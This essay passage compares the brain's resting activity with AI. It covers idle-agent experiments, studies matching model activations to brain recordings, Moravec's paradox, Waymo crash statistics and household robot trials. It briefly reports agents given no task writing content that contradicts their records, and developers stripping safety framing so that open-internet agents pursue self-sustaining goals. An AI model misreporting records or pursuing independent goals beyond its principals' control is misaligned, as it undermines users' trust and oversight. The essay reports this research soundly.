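Experience replay, a method from reinforcement learning, more closely resembles what the brain does at rest. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward, such as points in a game. Engineers have long had such programs store their past experiences and train on random samples of them alongside new ones. This stops recent experience from overwriting older lessons, which memory replay in the hippocampus may also do for an animal. But a person's hippocampus can replay the morning's events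 in the afternoon, while a language model's weights stay fixed once its developers release it, so any replay happens before release.

The nearest thing to upkeep during idle time is in agents, which are programs that let a language model act in a series of steps, such as opening files or running code. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes one that starts work on its own after its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It chooses its jobs from built-in routines for checking its files and improving its tools. Its rules allow it to inspect, report and make reversible repairs, but not to publish, spend money or make destructive changes. The evidence is one overnight session that the developers chose as an illustration, so it shows that the arrangement can work but not how often it helps.

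### Agents with nothing to do

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied what language models produce when a program keeps them running without a task. The program ran each model in a loop, where its last output in one cycle became a private note to itself at the start of the next. The model also had a memory store and could message a human operator, who replied but never wrote first. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run.

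In 7 of the 18 runs, the model invented a project and worked on it. One version of OpenAI's o3 read about how ants find routes by following scent trails, proposed an algorithm with "negative" scents that repel, wrote a simulation it couldn't run, and found four errors by going through the code step by step. In another 4 runs, the model experimented on itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its own notes instead, and recorded that the prediction had failed. In the other 7 runs, the model wrote philosophy about its own nature. OpenAI's two models always produced projects, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 always wrote philosophy.

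Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data. The instructions also matter, because they described the model as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so it is not surprising that none of the models just waited. With three runs per model, it is hard to tell how stable the patterns are.

Agents with a similar amount of freedom did much less in a more ordinary setting. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, built four sets of office files, including a city's budget proposals and a hospital's staffing plans, and planted problems in them that a careful reader could find. They gave ten models one of four instructions, three of them open-ended, such as "Do what you want." Each model ran 15 times with each instruction and each set of files:

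10 models × 4 instructions × 4 sets of files × 15 runs = 2,400 runs

With the open-ended instructions, the agents read the records in 97% of runs but produced a document or a task of their own in only 19%. In 80%, the agent wrote no file and kept going until it ran out of turns or time. Kozachek and Srivastava call these runs "idle", though the agents stayed active and spent over a quarter of all turns rereading files. When instructed to write a summary, the agents produced something in 86% of runs, but read the records first in only half of them.

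When given no task, one model never produced anything, while another produced something in 90% of runs, mostly filler. Many of the models are small or more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took part only in a later test, worked on one of the planted problems in 87% of runs when told to look at the files and see what needed doing. But in 35% of its runs it also wrote something that contradicted the records.

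A third experiment, described in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), gave bodies to 13 copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 and put them on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each ran for 30 hours. The island and the agent's working memory reset every hour, but the agent kept its notes. The agents stacked towers, spelled their names in cubes, set up bowling and basketball, and drew pictures on the ground. Some ran experiments, and six discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed.

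This activity made the agents better at tasks nobody had asked them to practise. Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent an hour to build as many five-block towers as possible. Of the 13 experienced agents, 8 built more than two, compared with 2 of the 13 newcomers. When asked to move objects to the island's highest point, the experienced agents moved 10.3 on average and the newcomers 3.5. Both groups had identical weights, so the improvement was in the notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from one agent's notes, its tower count fell from six to two, but its scores on the other tasks didn't change.

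The agents had some direction from a file that described them as curious and easily bored, and from a program that prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Sometimes an agent rested by answering each prompt with a single full stop. So a "resting" agent computes very little, and only when a program prompts it.

*OpenLife* (2026) describes a more ambitious experiment with six agents on the open internet. The original software told the agent it had no independent goals and encouraged it to stay silent when idle. The developers removed both messages and described the agent as artificial life. The agents became more active but never self-sustaining, partly because the software for long self-directed work wasn't good enough and partly because they had almost no way to earn money online.

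### Comparing models with brain recordings

A model can resemble a brain in what its internal numbers, called activations, represent, even if it computes only on request. Researchers test this by giving people and models the same material and comparing brain recordings with the activations.

Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, used fMRI scans of 170 people thinking of original uses for everyday objects. They focused mainly on the default mode network, which helps people generate ideas. They gave the same instructions and objects to 20 language models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters.

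They couldn't compare a brain region and a model's layer directly, because one produces blood-oxygen readings and the other produces thousands of abstract numbers. So they compared distances. For each pair of objects, say a kite and a brick, they measured how different the brain's two responses were, and did the same for the model. A person who saw 23 objects gives

23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs

If the pairs that produce similar responses in the brain also tend to produce similar activations in the model, the two lists of distances are correlated, and the model is called "aligned" with the brain. The researchers then adjusted each score for how noisy that person's scans were.

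Larger models and models that gave more original answers were better aligned with the default mode network (correlations of 0.55 and 0.52). These correlations describe differences between models, not how closely any one model's activations matched the brain. Size accounts for about 30% of the variation in alignment among 20 models. The result for size depends on using the activations for the last token of the prompt, while the result for originality depends on averaging over all the tokens.

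Neither correlation appeared when people listed an object's properties, or in a brain network for movement, so both seem related to creative thinking. But alignment was about as high for listing properties as for thinking creatively, so much of it probably comes from knowledge of the objects themselves. The correlations also weakened once the models began writing answers. Ismayilzada and colleagues used each model's best-matching layer, which inflates the scores, but the correlation with model size remained after they corrected for this.

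This doesn't show that language models have something like a default mode network, because the people in the scanner were working hard on a task and the comparison depended on giving the model the same task. When the researchers replaced the instructions with nothing or with a row of symbols, the links with size and originality disappeared. Researchers couldn't run this comparison in the same way on a daydream, because they wouldn't know what the person was thinking about and would have nothing to show the model.

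Ngo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Path to Intelligence*, studied a simpler task that is closer to routine behaviour. Patients with electrodes inside their brains pressed a button when a dot changed colour, which happened half a second or a second and a half after it appeared. The researchers turned each trial into text, with one word for every hundredth of a second, and gave it to a language model along with a few examples. They then trained a formula to predict the electrical activity at each electrode from the model's activations. The predictions followed the real signal fairly well.

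They also looked for the moments at which short-delay and long-delay trials differed most, in the brain and in the converted activations. In the first window of half a second, the two peaks were within 50 milliseconds of each other in 29% of cases, and in the next two windows, each a second long, in 14% and 7%. We can work out what chance alone would give. If two peaks fall at random in a window of length L, the probability that they are within t of each other is

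1 − (1 − t/L)²

With a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, that is 19% for the first window and about 10% for each of the others. Agreement is therefore somewhat better than chance around the first half-second and no better than chance later.

Even a much closer fit would not show how the two systems work. On some sundials the shadow moves 15 degrees an hour, so multiplying its angle by a constant gives the time on a quartz watch. The sundial and the watch carry the same information but work by different mechanisms. Similarly, a formula that predicts brain signals from a model's activations shows that both contain the same information, and Ngo and colleagues accept that different mechanisms produce the signals and the activations. Their formula also includes a small multilayer neural network, which can fit more patterns than a linear formula can.

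### Does AI need ongoing activity?

In 2026 AI systems proved major theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. The systems had fixed weights, worked in response to a request, and were inactive before and after. If proving a hard theorem counts as high-level thought, then high-level thought doesn't require a system that stays active between tasks. Even a model's long written reasoning starts with the question and stops with the answer, so it corresponds to the one extra watt a brain uses for hard arithmetic, not to its baseline of 19 watts. Some of that baseline may go to maintaining the brain's changing synapses, which a machine with fixed weights doesn't need to do.

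The opposing argument is that a model doesn't learn from proving a theorem as a person does. The proof slightly changes the person as a mathematician, but the model's weights stay the same, though its developers may use the proof to train the next version. Cloos and colleagues describe learning continually from changing experience, as people do, as a major open challenge. Their agents worked around this by writing notes, but the notes developed problems that better upkeep might have prevented. One agent recorded that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. This was false, and it made the agent one of the weakest tower builders in the group. The agents also rarely deleted anything, so the notes kept growing. People who think AI still needs something like ongoing activity can point out that neuroscientists suspect the resting brain of doing this kind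 of upkeep, which includes sorting memories, dropping what is wrong and fitting new lessons in with old ones.

The first argument seems right about reasoning, and the second seems right about memory. They conflict only if a machine has to work on its memory the way a brain does. A brain stores its knowledge in the same synapses it thinks with, and it can't switch them off, so it presumably has to maintain them while they are in use. A computer can copy its notes or weights, work on the copy for an hour, and then go idle. Current agents mostly lack a good way to do that work, and it is much less clear that they would gain anything from being active the rest of the time.

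Researchers could test whether reorganising notes helps an agent by giving two copies the same experience and letting only one reorganise its notes before the next task. Cloos and colleagues' main comparison can't settle the question, because their experienced agents had both seen more of the island and written more about it. But when the researchers erased one agent's false belief about stacking from its notes, it built significantly taller towers, so at least that agent would have benefited from checking its notes.

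## Machines doing tasks people do without attention

Language models now do a lot of work that people find hard, but machines have a much more uneven record on things people do while thinking about something else. Driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers in the cities where they operate, but in the best published test of a household robot, the robot failed at more than four in ten chores in unfamiliar homes.

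### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Epoch AI gives the example of multiplying ten-digit numbers, which few people can do in their heads but computers could do in the 1950s. Almost anyone can pick out every cat in a photograph, but computers didn't match people at that until the 2010s.

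Moravec's explanation was that seeing and moving are very old skills, so natural selection has had far longer to improve them than to improve arithmetic. *Ripples and Puddles* compares human calculation to small ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which can form only when the pool is calm. People can partly calm it by concentrating hard. A computer is more like a shallow pan, where ripples form easily because there is no turbulence.

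On this view, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computing it needs. Mental arithmetic feels hard because the brain is badly suited to it, while a large, well-tuned visual system makes watching the road feel easy. This fits the finding that hard thought barely raises the brain's energy use, although that finding has other explanations. It also implies that steering without paying attention could need more computing than mental arithmetic the driver finds hard.

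One objection is that old skills aren't always easy. Mind Matters (2018) points out that chess strategy derives from warfare, which probably began long before recorded history and was never easy, and that walking is hard to learn. The warfare example is fairly weak, because even prehistoric warfare is much younger than eyesight, but the walking example is better. Cars are too recent for us to have evolved to drive them, so driving must feel effortless partly because of practice, even if it relies on old systems for vision and movement.

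Epoch AI accepts that Moravec's explanation captures something important but thinks it is incomplete. The contrast also depends on which kinds of reasoning we pick. Early computers were good at tasks with a few exact rules, such as arithmetic, but AI systems didn't prove major open theorems until 2026. The most recent robot experiments give some reason to believe that the amount of available training data may matter as much as how long ago a skill evolved.

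### Driverless cars

Waymo runs about 4,000 driverless taxis in 11 American cities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system*. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

Waymo compares its cars' crashes with police records of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, where average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. They had 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. To make the comparison fairer, Waymo leaves out motorways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

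An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted only those that a person would normally have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

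Both studies use a benchmark that includes drunk, drowsy and reckless drivers. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, notes that many safety experts would prefer to compare the cars with professional drivers or with people driving well. The best comparison for a low-attention state would be sober commuters on familiar roads, but nobody seems to have published a crash rate for them. They probably crash less than average because they are sober, though inattention must raise their risk somewhat.

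Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes five nearly flawless rides with three companies in one week, and explains why a few good rides are poor evidence that a car can drive as safely as a person. Human drivers have 4.06 reportable crashes per million miles, which is about one every 250,000 miles, or 25,000 ten-mile commutes. Only Waymo has published data on enough driverless miles to compare with that rate. In October, Tesla's robotaxis in California still had a safety driver behind the wheel.

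Waymo's cars also get some help from people. When a car is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote assistant, whose advice the software may accept or reject. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February, when the company had 3,000 cars and provided over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants had been busy every minute, that would have been

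70 assistants × 168 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes per ride

So people can't be secretly driving the cars, although they may still make a difference in the hardest moments. How often staff help is unclear, because all seven companies that Senator Edward Markey asked refused to say. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, also describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information.

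### Household robots

Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company, tested its control model Helix 2.5 in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) reports that Figure had collected no data in those homes, and that the toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robot. The robot got no credit for partly finishing a task, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The success rates below come from NOWnews' *免特訓直接上工！美打掃機器人親民價比鐘點工便宜 鋪床摺衣都行*, a Taiwanese report on the test.

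| Task | What counted as success | Time limit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, duvet smooth | 1 minute per pillow and per side | 67% |
| Folding towels | all four corners within an inch of each other | 3 minutes per towel | 62% |
| Tidying a living room | 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 40% |

Across all 420 attempts, the robot succeeded 56% of the time. Tidying probably came last because one dropped toy ruins the whole attempt. If each of 14 toys is equally likely to go wrong, independently of the others, a 40% chance of getting them all into the basket means that the chance for each toy is

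0.40^(1/14) ≈ 0.94

A robot that handles 94% of toys correctly would still fail to tidy the room more often than not. People have a big advantage because they pick up what they drop, usually without thinking about it. A robot can sometimes do this too. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports Figure's statement that its robot could recover from mistakes without direct human help.

Figure also tested how much of this success came from Index, its collection of over 16 million videos of people doing things. It trained two versions of the model, identical except that only one first learned from Index. That version succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for the other. This is decent evidence that housework was so hard for machines partly because they lacked data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text, and robots had nothing comparable. Evolution might still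 explain why a child needs so much less practice than a robot.

Working in an unfamiliar home is harder than what people usually do without attention, such as folding their own towels in their own bedroom. Figure's earlier model, Helix 02, had the advantage of learning from data collected where it would work. It could unload a dishwasher, and it ran a logistics operation for 200 hours without human control. But most people could also make a stranger's bed while chatting. Physical Intelligence, which develops robot control models, considers this ability to generalise a bigger challenge than agility. A robot clearing up after dinner has to grip a spoon it has never seen by the handle, even when the spoon is under a pile of dirty plates.

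Nobody yet sells a robot that does housework reliably without help. The robotics company Figure cautions that it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics. Its rival 1X is taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar chores, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

### How much computing routine tasks use

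The household results don't show how much computing housework needs, because the robot fails 44% of the time and we can't tell whether its computer is powerful enough. Driving is a better test. Companies usually rate car computers in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, mostly at low precision. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) puts the custom chips in its cars at over 1,000 TOPS, or 10^15 operations per second, and the cars also have other processors. One of the custom chips combines data from the cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). It reaches 160 TOPS at 8 bits on less than 75 watts, according to ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Two of these would reach only 320 TOPS, so the larger figure probably includes other chips or lower-precision arithmetic.

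Tesla doesn't disclose its chip's speed. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* estimates 216 to 576 TOPS, based on Elon Musk's remark that the chip is three to eight times as powerful as the previous one. The table compares these speeds with two of Carlsmith's figures for the whole brain.

| Hardware | Operations per second | Share of Carlsmith's best guess (10^15) | Share of the top of Carlsmith's range (10^17) |
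|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's sensor chip | 1.6 × 10^14 | 16% | 0.16% |
| Tesla's current car chip | 2.2 to 5.8 × 10^14 | 22 to 58% | 0.2 to 0.6% |
| Waymo's custom chips together | over 10^15 | over 100% | over 1% |

If the brain does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s, a Waymo car drives with a few per cent of the computing that a human driver's brain does. The car has a few thousandths of the 10^18 FLOP/s figure for emulating every spike. But it has about as much computing power as the whole brain at Carlsmith's best guess, and a hundred times as much at the bottom of Carlsmith's range (10^13 FLOP/s). So the claim that a routine task takes only a small part of the brain's computing is well supported for a copy of the brain's activity, but much less certain for the brain's useful work. Tesla's smaller figure doesn't settle the matter, because its robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers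 when they started in Austin, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

The car's computer is probably more powerful than driving requires. Waymo built it as two independent halves, each able to take over if the other fails. It processes images from 13 cameras, while a person has two eyes and sees sharply only in a small area. Waymo has increased its computing power 20-fold in eight years, so if the increase applies to the whole computer, its cars had only around 5 × 10^13 operations per second in 2018. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It has presumably used the extra computing to react faster and drive on harder streets.

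Moravec's idea that perception needs more computing than reasoning holds up reasonably well for driving and writing. Writing a paragraph with Kimi K3 takes about 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s, under a hundredth of the capacity of a Waymo car's custom chips. Even if the car used only a tenth of that capacity, it would use more than ten times as much computing per second as the language model. But a car has to respond within a fraction of a second, while a language model can spread its work over minutes. A hard proof may also take far more computing in total than a drive home.

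### What else a person on autopilot does

A driver who steers while thinking about dinner usually also notices if something strange happens, can immediately stop and do something else, and can remember parts of the trip.

Of these abilities, noticing the unexpected has been tested most in machines, with mixed results on public roads. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where average human drivers would have had 93, so they evidently detect people stepping into the road. Self-driving cars have more trouble with rarer situations. Engadget lists Waymo recalls after cars drove into flooded streets, closed roads and construction zones, and a Zoox recall after a car failed to identify smoke and drove into an active emergency. In November, federal regulators were still investigating whether Waymo's software fix had stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses, according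 to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). People make some of these mistakes too, and drivers miss a good deal on familiar roads, but a daydreaming parent would probably recognise a school bus with its stop sign out, because they know what it is for.

Tests of switching between tasks have been much more limited. In the 30 homes, Figure used a separate, fixed version of Helix 2.5 for each chore, so the results don't show whether a robot could leave the towels to deal with a pan boiling over. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* comes closer to testing this. Two robots running one control model opened doors, hung up clothes, took out rubbish and made a bed together in under two minutes. But the demonstration had no success rate, and all the tasks were part of one job.

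A car's computer logs data as it drives, and the log surely holds more than a commuter remembers of the trip. But a person uses the few things they remember, for example by telling a neighbour that the bridge is closed. The crash studies don't test this use of memory.

A machine could also plan dinner while driving if a language model ran alongside the driving software. The extra arithmetic would use under 1% of the capacity of Waymo's custom chips, but a model as large as K3 needs so much memory that it would have to run in a data centre. Nobody seems to have tested such a pair against a distracted human driver. Running both programs wouldn't be enough to match the person, whose mind stops wandering when the road needs attention. A fair test would check whether the language model stops planning dinner when the car ahead brakes, and whether it can resume afterwards.
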